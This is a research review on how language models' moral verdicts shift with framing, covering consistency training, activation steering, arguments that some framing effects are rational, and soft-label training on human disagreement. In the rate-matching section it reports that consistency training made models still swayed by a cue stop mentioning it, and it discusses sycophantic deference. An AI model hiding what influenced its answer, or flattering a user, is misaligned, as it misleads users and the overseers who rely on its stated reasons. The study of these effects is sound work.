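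In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind team, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a new method that works inside the network. Activation consistency training, or ACT, compares the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each word or word fragment. Its loss is

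L = E‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training, h₀ is the activations of the original model, which stay fixed, and E averages over layers and positions in the text. The comparison covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran a small Gemma model on prompts with a cue suggesting a wrong answer and replaced its activations with those from the same prompts without the cue. The model then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

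The training data for the main experiment were science and reasoning questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
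| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Both methods raised the Gemma models' scores by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by three points, while ACT's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Training worked better when the target replies came from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini avoided the suggested answer less often than before training, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90% to 66%.

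Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, kept the same pairs of prompts but matched other parts of the network. One of their losses compares hidden states inside the feed-forward blocks by the angle between them (cosine distance). Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare attention weights, which set how much each word draws on earlier words. Both did better than BCT on held-out sycophancy tests, averaged over five models. ACT remained the best at resisting a suggested answer on MMLU.

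None of these experiments tested moral verdicts, and extending them to framing is not straightforward. A developer can delete a user's opinion from a prompt to get a clean question, but a moral case has to be worded somehow, and neither "five will be saved" nor "one will be killed" is the clean version of the other. If the developer chooses the "save" text as the clean prompt, BCT trains the model to give both versions the verdict it gave to the "save" text. The model becomes consistent, but its verdict depends on which text the developer chose.

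### Matching rates instead of replies

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need a clean version. They started from a different problem with BCT. BCT trains the model to reproduce a whole reply, so it also penalises any mention of the cue, and the model can learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it.

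Rate matching requires agreement only on a property that the developer selects, such as whether the reply calls the act permissible. The model writes many replies to each version of the prompt. Let T be 1 if a reply has the property and 0 if it doesn't, p the share of replies to this version that have it, and p_ref the share that the developer wants to match. Each reply earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

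Suppose a model picks the suggested answer in 40% of its replies when the cue is present and in 5% when it is absent. With the cue, each reply that picks the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and each of the others gets +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded replies more likely, so the 40% rate falls toward 5%. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero. The rest of the reply doesn't affect the reward, so the model can still mention the cue.

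The reference rate can come from one version or from the average over all of them. For the trolley case, a developer could train the model to move its verdict rates on the "save" and "kill" versions toward their average, without treating either version as clean. If the model can give more than two verdicts, the reward applies to each verdict separately, so the full distributions of verdicts come to match across versions.

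Using an average again requires an anchor, because both rates could drift together toward 0 or 1. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that holds each reference version at its starting rate, though they did not need it in their experiments. If every framing were in the reference group, that reward would preserve the framing effect by holding each framing at its own starting rate, so a developer would have to hold the average at its starting rate instead.

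They compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong answer, then tested that cue and five others on very hard multiple-choice questions with known answers, not on moral verdicts. BCT did better on the cue from training. On the other five, the methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced cue-following in GPT OSS on average. They compared one reply with the cue against one reply without it, so some of the changes they counted must be due to chance.

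Among replies that switched to the suggested answer, BCT made both models mention the cue much less often. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five new cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often.

Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but much more computation. It required 128 replies to each version of every question, or more than 16,000 in all.

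### Editing internal states

VALIGN changes no weights. It adds an instruction to the prompt and edits the network's internal state as the model reads a case. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested it on moral dilemmas, together with medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles, all from their FRAGILE benchmark. It works in three stages:

1. The developer asks the model what values it bases its decisions on and records the hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the end of the question. After some processing to remove differences of style, this gives a direction w that stands for the model's values.
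2. For many scenarios, the developer subtracts the hidden state for the plain text from the hidden state for a framed version. The framings here make the options more or less vivid, or stress their short-term or long-term effects. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which these differences vary most.
3. When the model reads a new case, an instruction tells it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to judge by its core values. VALIGN then adds some of the value direction to the hidden state, h* = h + αw, and removes the four framing directions, h′ = h* − Σ(h* · vᵢ)vᵢ.

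The edited state has no component left along the four framing directions. But VALIGN edits the state at only one layer and only at the last position in the text, so the framing can still affect the verdict through other positions.

The table shows the share of decisions that changed between the plain and framed texts, before and after VALIGN. "Values" means the scenario's wording appeals to particular values.

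| Model | Values | Time horizon | Vividness | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% → 12.8% | 30.2% → 13.3% | 17.4% → 13.4% | 28.6% → 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% → 31.5% | 23.0% → 16.8% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 21.9% → 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% → 32.5% | 37.9% → 19.5% | 14.0% → 11.3% | 32.3% → 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced flips in every model and for every kind of framing, but the overall reduction ranged from more than half in Llama to about a sixth in Mistral. These figures combine moral dilemmas with the other three kinds of decision, so they don't show how much VALIGN helped with moral verdicts alone.

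Hwang and colleagues also tried simpler remedies, all of which made flips more common. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate to 51–53%. A model choosing randomly between two options would flip about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general instead of making them more sensitive to framing.

Leaving out parts of VALIGN on the Llama model showed that each part handles different framings. When the four framing directions were not removed, flips under time-horizon framing rose to 45.6%, compared with 30.2% for the unedited model. Skipping this step made no real difference under value-laden framing, which had not been used to find those directions. Under that framing, flips rose from 12.8% with the full method to 23.7% without the instruction and 28.7% without the value direction.

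## The case for letting some verdicts vary with the framing

The methods above penalise any change of verdict between the framings in the training set, including changes that people could defend. Psychologists and philosophers have offered three defences of such changes. First, a speaker's choice of words can carry information about the facts. Second, different descriptions can bring out different genuine reasons. Third, consistency may be a norm that other reasons sometimes override.

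### What a speaker's wording reveals

"Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent descriptions of a cup, but people don't choose between them at random. In an experiment that McKenzie and Nelson published in 2003, participants were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Other participants, given only the description, were more likely to infer that the cup had started full if it was described as "half empty".

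In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) used this finding to criticize the invariance principle. They call two framings information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker picked. Framings that fail this test "leak" information, and a listener who responds to that information need not be irrational, even if the framings are logically equivalent.

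A defender of invariance might answer that whatever follows from "the cup is half full" also follows from "the cup is half empty". Sher and McKenzie accept this in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, but point out that a listener also knows which sentence the speaker chose. The fact that he said "half full" is not equivalent to the fact that he said "half empty".

In one experiment on how speakers choose a framing, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if the die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. When a colour came up more often than people would have expected, they tended to mention that colour.

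A listener can use this habit and Bayes' rule to infer from the speaker's wording which kind of die was rolled. Suppose that half of the dice that gave this result had one black side and half had five. After hearing "black three times out of six", the listener should put the probability that the die has one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the same rolls are described as "white three times out of six", the probability should be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

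Listeners seem to make such inferences without noticing. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one. The experimenters asked them to pour water from one to the other and then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. When asked for a half-empty cup, participants more often chose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

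Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a brilliant research team to some people and a hopeless one to others, with the same rate of successful projects for both. When asked to report the team's record, people who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely than the others to give its success rate instead of its failure rate. A listener can therefore take a speaker's choice to report successes as an implicit recommendation.

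Suppose a surgeon presses a reluctant patient to have an operation, and somebody asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. "An operation that 15% of patients don't survive" suggests that the death rate is high for surgery of this kind, while "an operation that 85% of patients survive" suggests that it is low. How hard a surgeon may press depends partly on how the operation compares with the alternatives, so a reader has some reason to judge the surgeon more harshly after reading the first wording.

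The first wording may also show that the person asking disapproves of the surgeon, but that disapproval is a much weaker reason to condemn him. A patient has good reason to heed a doctor's unspoken recommendation, because the doctor knows more about the treatment. A chatbot has no such reason to defer to a party to the quarrel, and it would be sycophantic if it did.

### Whether inference explains the effect

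These experiments show that speakers leak information and listeners pick it up, but listeners' evaluations could still change for some other reason, such as the pleasant associations of the word "survive". Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) by dividing a framing experiment between pairs of people.

Their 414 students read about a basketball player who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". One group rated his value to a team from 0 to 10, averaging 4.93 under the first wording and 3.42 under the second. A second group instead estimated the typical player's success rate. Those who read "made" put it at 42%, and those who read "missed" put it at 49%. Each estimate then went to a student in a third group, who also read the player's record in both wordings and rated him.

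Students in the third group read the same description of the player, but rated him 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone produced a gap about two-thirds as large as the original framing effect. Leong and colleagues could not distinguish the two gaps statistically, so inference might account for all of the effect or for considerably less than two-thirds. The text also called the player's record "quite unusual", which may have encouraged larger inferences than usual. In a second experiment, the framing effect was smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, who had less need to guess what was typical.

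Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, instead made the wording less informative. Across six experiments with 1,211 people, the framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors. A sensible listener would likewise give less weight to the wording of a speaker who picks whichever wording suits him, which is the situation behind the worry about steering. When the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording, though, the effect shrank only in some experiments. On the leakage account it should have shrunk there too, since a wording that nobody chose reveals nothing about the speaker, so some of the effect probably has another cause.

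Many people also think it is reasonable to be influenced by wording. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let herself be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% of patients cured" and "20% of patients remain sick". Just over half thought it would be in her interest. The share barely changed when participants first read an argument for invariance, an argument about leakage, or both.

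None of these experiments asked for a moral verdict. They tested attribute framing, in which the wording describes one property of one thing and it is fairly clear what a listener could infer. The disease problem is harder to explain this way because each version describes both programmes in the same terms, and it isn't obvious why a speaker who says "saved" about both would be recommending the certain one.

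Sher and McKenzie looked for such a hint in preliminary experiments. Participants read full descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then completed sentences describing the programmes to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, whereas the original problem uses one wording throughout. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues still considered leakage unproven for this kind of choice.

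The psychologist David Mandel gave a different explanation in 2014, arguing that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". In leakage arguments, the two wordings are logically equivalent, but on Mandel's reading they aren't. If at least 200 people are saved, the certain programme saves 200 or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average. If at least 400 people die, the certain programme saves 200 or fewer. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible would then be right to prefer the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. The gamble's figures can't be read the same way, because nobody can save more than all 600 people.

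Mandel's explanation fits an earlier experiment by Anton Kühberger, in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the explanation covers every case. People show the same effect in choices about money, where they are unlikely to read a sure gain of a stated sum as "at least" that sum.

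Neither leakage nor Mandel's reading gives a reason to reject invariance once a text settles the relevant facts. The trolley description nearly does this, since it specifies who stands on which track and what the switch does. Readers can then learn little from the choice between "save" and "kill" except what the speaker thinks of throwing the switch.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects in people who already know all the facts and know that their two descriptions fit the same act. In work published in 2020 and 2022, he takes one of his main examples from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy when the wind drops, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will let the ships sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

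- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are one and the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If o is an outcome, F₁(o) and F₂(o) are two framings of it, and A is an alternative, a person has quasi-cyclical preferences when

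F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and the person knows that both framings describe o. In an ordinary cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever she picks, she prefers something else. It may look as if Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle too, since the first and last items are the same act. Bermúdez replies that people never choose between bare outcomes. They choose between outcomes as they conceive of them, and Agamemnon conceives of this one in two ways.

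He then argues that having such preferences can be rational. We prefer things for reasons, and a description can make some reasons obvious and others hard to notice. Agamemnon gives more weight to his duty to the fleet when he thinks of the sacrifice as obeying a goddess, and to his duty as a father when he thinks of it as killing his child. Someone deliberating properly about a complicated choice should be sensitive to all the reasons that bear on it, and so should look at it under more than one description. According to Bermúdez, the resulting preferences are rational because they come from rational deliberation.

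Another of his examples involves fairness. Two people are stuck in a car in a snowdrift, and each can dig or stay inside. Looking only at his own interests, the first person would most like to stay inside while the other digs, then for both to dig, then to dig alone, and last for nobody to dig. But one reason he prefers shared digging to digging alone is that it is fairer, and on reflection he sees that his favourite outcome is unfair in the same way. That gives him a reason to think about what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. He now ranks shared digging first when he thinks as "we", but still ranks it below staying inside while the other digs when he thinks as "I".

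The snowdrift example supports the claim that people should consider a choice under several descriptions. It also shows how doing so can settle the choice, because fairness appears as a value in both framings and favours one of them. Agamemnon has nothing similar to settle his choice. He was right to think about the sacrifice in both ways, but it doesn't follow that he should keep both preferences afterwards. Most of the published replies concern that inference.

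### Replies to Bermúdez

One commentator holds that Agamemnon's preferences apply only when other things are equal. All else equal, he would rather obey the goddess than fail the fleet, and would rather fail the fleet than kill his daughter. These preferences don't conflict, just as someone can consistently prefer tea to coffee and cheap drinks to expensive ones, even when the tea costs more. Agamemnon's trouble is that other things aren't equal, because obeying the goddess means killing Iphigenia.

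This means he no longer appears to rank one act both above and below the same alternative. It doesn't tell him what to do, but neither does Bermúdez's account. The same commentator adds that a theorist can keep the extensionality principle by counting the framing as part of what a person chooses, so the two descriptions refer to different objects of choice. The serious drawback is that if every difference of framing makes a different object, nobody can violate extensionality, and the students who changed their answers between "saved" and "die" did nothing inconsistent.

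A related reply distinguishes preferences that take everything into account from those that set some considerations aside. When Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience, he sets aside his duty to his daughter, so his preference is partial. On this view, extensionality applies only to preferences that take everything into account. This seems right for moral verdicts, since "Was it wrong?" usually asks for a judgment on the whole case. An act can be both loyal and cruel, and neither description is a verdict on whether it was permissible. The reply is less helpful when someone has considered everything and still has no overall preference, and its author allows that people need further principles for such cases.

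Sher and McKenzie take up those cases in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They see no reason why a rational person must meet this condition. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. Or she may accept two ways of valuing her options and have no rule for choosing between them. Sartre, for example, describes a student who could not decide between staying with his mother, which his duties as a son favored, and leaving to fight the Nazis, which his duties as a citizen favored.

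Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If the student were indifferent, any small improvement in one option, such as slightly better pay in the army, would decide his choice, and it obviously wouldn't. When neither option is better overall, his choice can change with the description without his ever choosing the worse option. Sher and McKenzie therefore agree with Bermúdez that framing effects can be rational, but they don't need to suppose that anyone prefers an act under one description and disprefers it under another. Each way of valuing the options ranks the acts regardless of how they are described. Their account requires extensionality for preferences but not for choices that preferences leave open.

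Of the three replies, this one explains the most, but it permits framing effects without recommending them. Where values are merely imprecise, Sher and McKenzie call the effects neither good nor bad in a single choice, and they warn that repeated choices raise further problems. Extending an example from McKenzie and colleagues shows why. Suppose someone gives one value between two and three times the weight of another. Option A scores 5 on both values, while option B scores 4 on the weightier value and 7.5 on the other. At a weight of 2, B leads 15.5 to 15, and at a weight of 3, A leads 20 to 19.5, so neither is better overall. A third option, C, scores 4.9 on the weightier value and 5 on the other. It is worse than A at any weight, but neither better nor worse than B overall. A person could swap A for B under one framing and B for C under another, and each swap would be permissible, but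 she would end up with a worse option than she started with.

A defence of one-off choices covers little of what a widely used chatbot does, because the chatbot makes repeated choices on a huge scale. Whether variation is defensible also depends on the question a developer asks. If neither of the student's options is better, a model asked "What should he do?" might reasonably answer either way. But if it is asked whether staying is permissible, or whether leaving is, it should say yes to each, whether the text dwells on his mother or on the war. Incomplete preferences can excuse variation in which option a model recommends, but not in whether it calls an option permissible.

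People are lukewarm about the appeal to several perspectives. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both wordings of a disease problem and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side. The roughly 20% who had changed their own answer averaged 1.3. The ratings hardly changed after participants read an argument that a problem can be seen from several perspectives and have no single right answer, and another argument for invariance. The results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test on the arguments.

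### Reasonable inconsistency

Leakage and Bermúdez's argument support particular reactions to particular descriptions. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions the general assumption that language models should be morally consistent. It distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes both justified and desirable. It treats consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model may depart from if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

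They direct this argument at recent benchmarks that count every inconsistency against a model, which they consider misguided and possibly counterproductive. They favour evaluating how a model reaches a judgment, and approaches that allow for a plurality of values, and they sketch their own benchmark.

It helps to distinguish kinds of consistency, because a model can improve on one and not another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, a model trained to argue about moral questions changed 6.6% of its verdicts when the options were swapped, down from 14.3% before training. But when each side of a conflict told the story, the model sided with both narrators about as often as before. A benchmark that tested only the order of options would have shown a clear improvement in consistency.

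How far Stenseke and colleagues' position would let framing affect verdicts depends on what counts as a recognisable reason. If a model changed its verdict on the trolley case because one text said "kill" and another said "save", it could hardly offer the difference in wording as a moral reason. But a model could offer an inference from the wording, such as "Your description suggests that this operation is unusually dangerous, and if so, the surgeon should not have pressed the patient." That would be a transparent reason, and the user could correct the inference if it was wrong.

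Emphasis framings are less straightforward. Suppose one account of a quarrel opens with a broken promise and another mentions the promise only near the end. A model might condemn the promise-breaker in the first case, citing the promise as its reason, and give a milder verdict in the second. But that reason applies equally to both accounts. Either the model overlooked the promise in the second account, which makes the milder verdict a mistake, or it considered the promise both times, in which case the promise can't explain why the verdicts differ. The requirement to give reasons would therefore rule out many effects of emphasis, but only if someone compares the two answers, since the reason would convince anyone who saw only one.

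Transparency is also hard to enforce, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it. In experiments by Imran and colleagues, bias-augmented consistency training had the side effect of making models that still followed a cue less likely to mention it. A developer who permits justified inconsistency needs a way to tell a real reason from one the model produced afterwards.

### What the arguments imply for a training target

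The leakage argument supports a model that infers the missing facts and judges accordingly. Let c be a fact that the text leaves open, such as whether the surgeon's operation is riskier than the usual one. For a case x in framing f, the probability of the verdict "wrong" should then be

q(wrong | x, f) = P(c | x, f) · q(wrong | x, c) + P(not c | x, f) · q(wrong | x, not c)

The framing affects the verdict only by changing the probability that the operation is unusually risky (c). Suppose the model should call the surgeon's conduct wrong with a probability of 0.8 if c is true and 0.3 if it isn't. If the two wordings were as informative as the descriptions of the dice, the probability of c would be 0.70 after "15% don't survive" and 0.21 after "85% survive", so the probability of the verdict "wrong" would be 0.65 after the first and 0.40 after the second. The difference should disappear if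 the text gave the death rate of the usual operation.

People's verdicts may not follow this formula. If 75% of readers condemned the surgeon under the first wording and 30% under the second, inference would justify about 25 points of the 45-point gap. A model trained on the frame-conditional target would learn the whole gap. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the direction of people's responses to attribute framing, so their work doesn't show that the size is right.

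Developers also cause a problem when they write a case and then have a program produce the opposite wording. No speaker chose the second version based on what they knew, so its wording has no link to the facts. Readers don't know this and will still draw their usual inferences. Their verdicts will therefore be a poor guide to the cases in the dataset, though they may be a good guide to how a model should read a message from an ordinary user.

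Bermúdez's argument supports a model that considers a case under several descriptions before it judges. The human data on framing rarely come from people who have done this. In the original disease experiment, each student read one wording, and nothing prompted them to think of the other. Bermúdez distinguishes such results from the framing effects he defends, because people in these experiments typically fail to notice that the options are the same. The 72% and 22% who chose the certain programme therefore show how people choose after reading only one of the two descriptions he would have them consider. A model that always worked through both descriptions would consider the same reasons whichever wording it was given, and would have little cause to answer differently.

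A developer who wants a model to reproduce the human split needs another justification, such as representing how people disagree or predicting how they will react. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), for instance, treat moral advice as a task of matching the distribution of human judgments on each dilemma. A pooled soft label could also serve that goal.

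## How models are trained to reproduce a spread of verdicts

Training on soft labels teaches a model how people divide over a case. Most experiments with this method use tasks like rating politeness or recognising images. Few use moral choices, and even fewer vary how those choices are framed.

### The loss and what it rewards

The usual loss for one case is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

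where p and q are the human shares and the model's probabilities, as before. This equals H(p) + KL(p‖q). H(p), the entropy, measures how divided the judges are, and training can't change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore also minimises the divergence.

Suppose again that 30 of 40 people say turning the trolley is permissible. If the model assigns probability q to "permissible", the loss is −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75. If the model computes q from a score with the standard logistic function, the slope of the loss with respect to that score is q − 0.75, so training moves q toward 0.75.

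With the majority verdict as a hard label, the slope is q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below 1. Each step therefore pushes the model closer to certainty, even though ten of the forty judges said "wrong". The target would be the same if all forty had agreed. On new cases, a model trained this way may still give intermediate probabilities, but these reflect uncertainty about the majority verdict rather than how divided people are.

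Reducing the forty judgments to a vote discards information about their spread. If the developer instead trains on each judgment as a separate example, the average loss equals the soft-label loss.

The order of p and q matters when a model can't match the human shares exactly. KL(p‖q) grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero for any verdict that some people chose, so it preserves minority verdicts better than KL(q‖p) does. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* and say that KL(q‖p) is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the majority verdict. This is wrong, because both forms reach their minimum of zero only when q = p.

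### Results on ordinary tasks

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed text and image representations, once with soft labels and once with majority labels. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's top answer matches the majority's.

| Task | Judgments per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft | Fall in divergence |
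|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 | 32% |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 | 16% |

Soft labels brought the models closer to the human distribution on every task without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report that divergence fell by 32% on average, but their results show a fall that large only on the image task, and the mean across the three tasks is about 20%.

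Part of such a gain could come from making the model less confident about everything. Label smoothing does this without extra judges by moving a fixed share of the probability from the majority label to all the labels equally. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared label smoothing with soft labels on the same sentence pairs. Smoothing lowered the divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, and soft labels lowered it to 0.136. Only soft labels raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the judges' disagreement, which was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels.

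Collecting more judgments can also correct wrong labels, and a study may wrongly credit soft labels with that improvement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of soft labels from the effect of corrected ones. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six judgments per image, and trained networks on either soft labels or majority labels drawn from the same judgments. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one network's accuracy was 73.7% with soft labels and 69.8% with the new majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues consider better calibration on difficult images the larger benefit.

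Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, applied the method to language models. Their data contained about 40 people's guesses at the next word in each of 2,687 contexts. They compared the model's distribution with the human one using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on all the guesses reduced the distance from 0.81 to 0.50, while training on only the most common guess reduced it to 0.56. Two halves of the human sample differed by 0.44, so there was little room for further improvement. However, the fine-tuned Mistral became worse at factual questions with a single right answer. A developer who trains a model to spread its verdicts on contested moral cases would need to check that it still gives consistent verdicts on clear ones.

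### How many judgments a case needs

Kohli also trained models on random subsets of the judges. The table shows what share of the full pool's improvement over majority labels was achieved with each number of judges. The full pool had 100 judges for sentence pairs and 58 for a second dataset, in which people rated conversations as safe or unsafe.

| Judges per item | Sentence pairs: divergence | Sentence pairs: ranking by disagreement | Safety: divergence | Safety: ranking by disagreement |
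|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten judges per case are enough to bring the model's probabilities close to the human shares, because the divergence between the two depends mostly on the size of the majority. Identifying the most contested cases takes 20 to 50 judges per case. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports a similar figure for measuring how polarised judges are, with little improvement beyond 20 per item. The Reddit dilemmas average 32 judgments each, which is within the 20 to 50 range.

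These figures are for a fixed set of items. Kohli did not test whether a given budget is better spent on more cases or on more judges per case. Kohli also used all the judges' verdicts to decide when to stop training, so a developer with only ten judges per case might get somewhat worse results.

### Moral disagreement

Developers can bring a model's moral verdicts closer to the human spread by prompting or by training. Russo and colleagues used prompting. On their Reddit dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Giving a model a commenter's age and gender did not help, and pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the gap only to 22 points. The models' reasons also drew on fewer values, with the ten most common making up 82% of all mentions, compared with 35% in people's reasons.

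Russo and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, starts from the values people cite when discussing dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For each answer, it samples a set of these values and instructs the model to judge by them, so repeated answers vary with the values sampled. They report a 64% improvement in alignment with human judgments. Unlike soft-label training, the method doesn't change the model's weights.

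Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, trained models on human decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. People and models were given facts such as the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while eight models picked that patient between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern of uncertainty.

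Another approach is to model each judge individually. The classifier in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) has a layer that learns how particular annotators label the moral content of texts. It needs the annotator's identity as input, and it predicts aggregated labels poorly.

All of this work concerns differences between people who judge the same case. No published study appears to train a model on separate verdict distributions for different framings of one moral case.

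### One distribution for each framing

The extension itself is simple. A developer could collect and use the data as follows:

1. Write each case in several framings that contain the same facts and end with the same question.
2. Assign each judge at random to one framing of each case. A judge may see many cases but never two versions of the same one.
3. Calculate the share of each verdict separately for each framing, which gives an estimate of p(y | x, f).
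4. Train on every text with its own shares, minimising Σ H(p(· | x, f), q(· | x, f)) over cases and framings.
5. Test on new cases, keeping all framings of a case on the same side of the split between training and test data.

Without random assignment, the groups may differ in more than the text they read. If supporters of an operation mostly read the survival wording and opponents the mortality wording, the difference in their opinions would look like a framing effect. Each judge sees only one version because people who see both may compare them and make their answers consistent.

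The closest existing work is SocSci210, a dataset from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It contains 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments, and each response is labelled with the person's experimental condition. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict each response from the person's demographics, the condition and the question. Averaging a model's predictions over the people in one condition gives an estimate of p(y | x, f), where the condition takes the place of the framing f.

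The researchers measured Wasserstein distance, or how far the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other, on a 0-to-1 scale. On 40 experiments not used in training, fine-tuning reduced the distance for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.205 to 0.151. Resampling the human data gave a distance of 0.125. In a separate test on new conditions from experiments that were used in training, the distance for a smaller Llama model fell 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063.

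The second result is less relevant to framing than it looks, because the score compares the model with people within each condition and doesn't measure whether the model predicts the difference between conditions. The model had already trained on answers to the same questions under other conditions. If the conditions changed people's answers only slightly, the model could score well by repeating those earlier answers and ignoring the new condition. A test of frame-conditional training should compare the difference in people's answers between two frames, p(y | x, f₁) − p(y | x, f₂), with the same difference in the model's answers.

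A small amount of suitable human data exists. In *The power of moral words* (2019), 221 people rated the morality of choices in a money game described with six verbs, including "steal", "take", "give" and "donate". Each person rated all six versions, so the design doesn't meet the second condition above. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) draws on an earlier study for human choices in 19 moral dilemmas under different framings, but uses them only as context for the models' answers. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments across framings, but these were about factual claims, not moral questions. Framing affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones.

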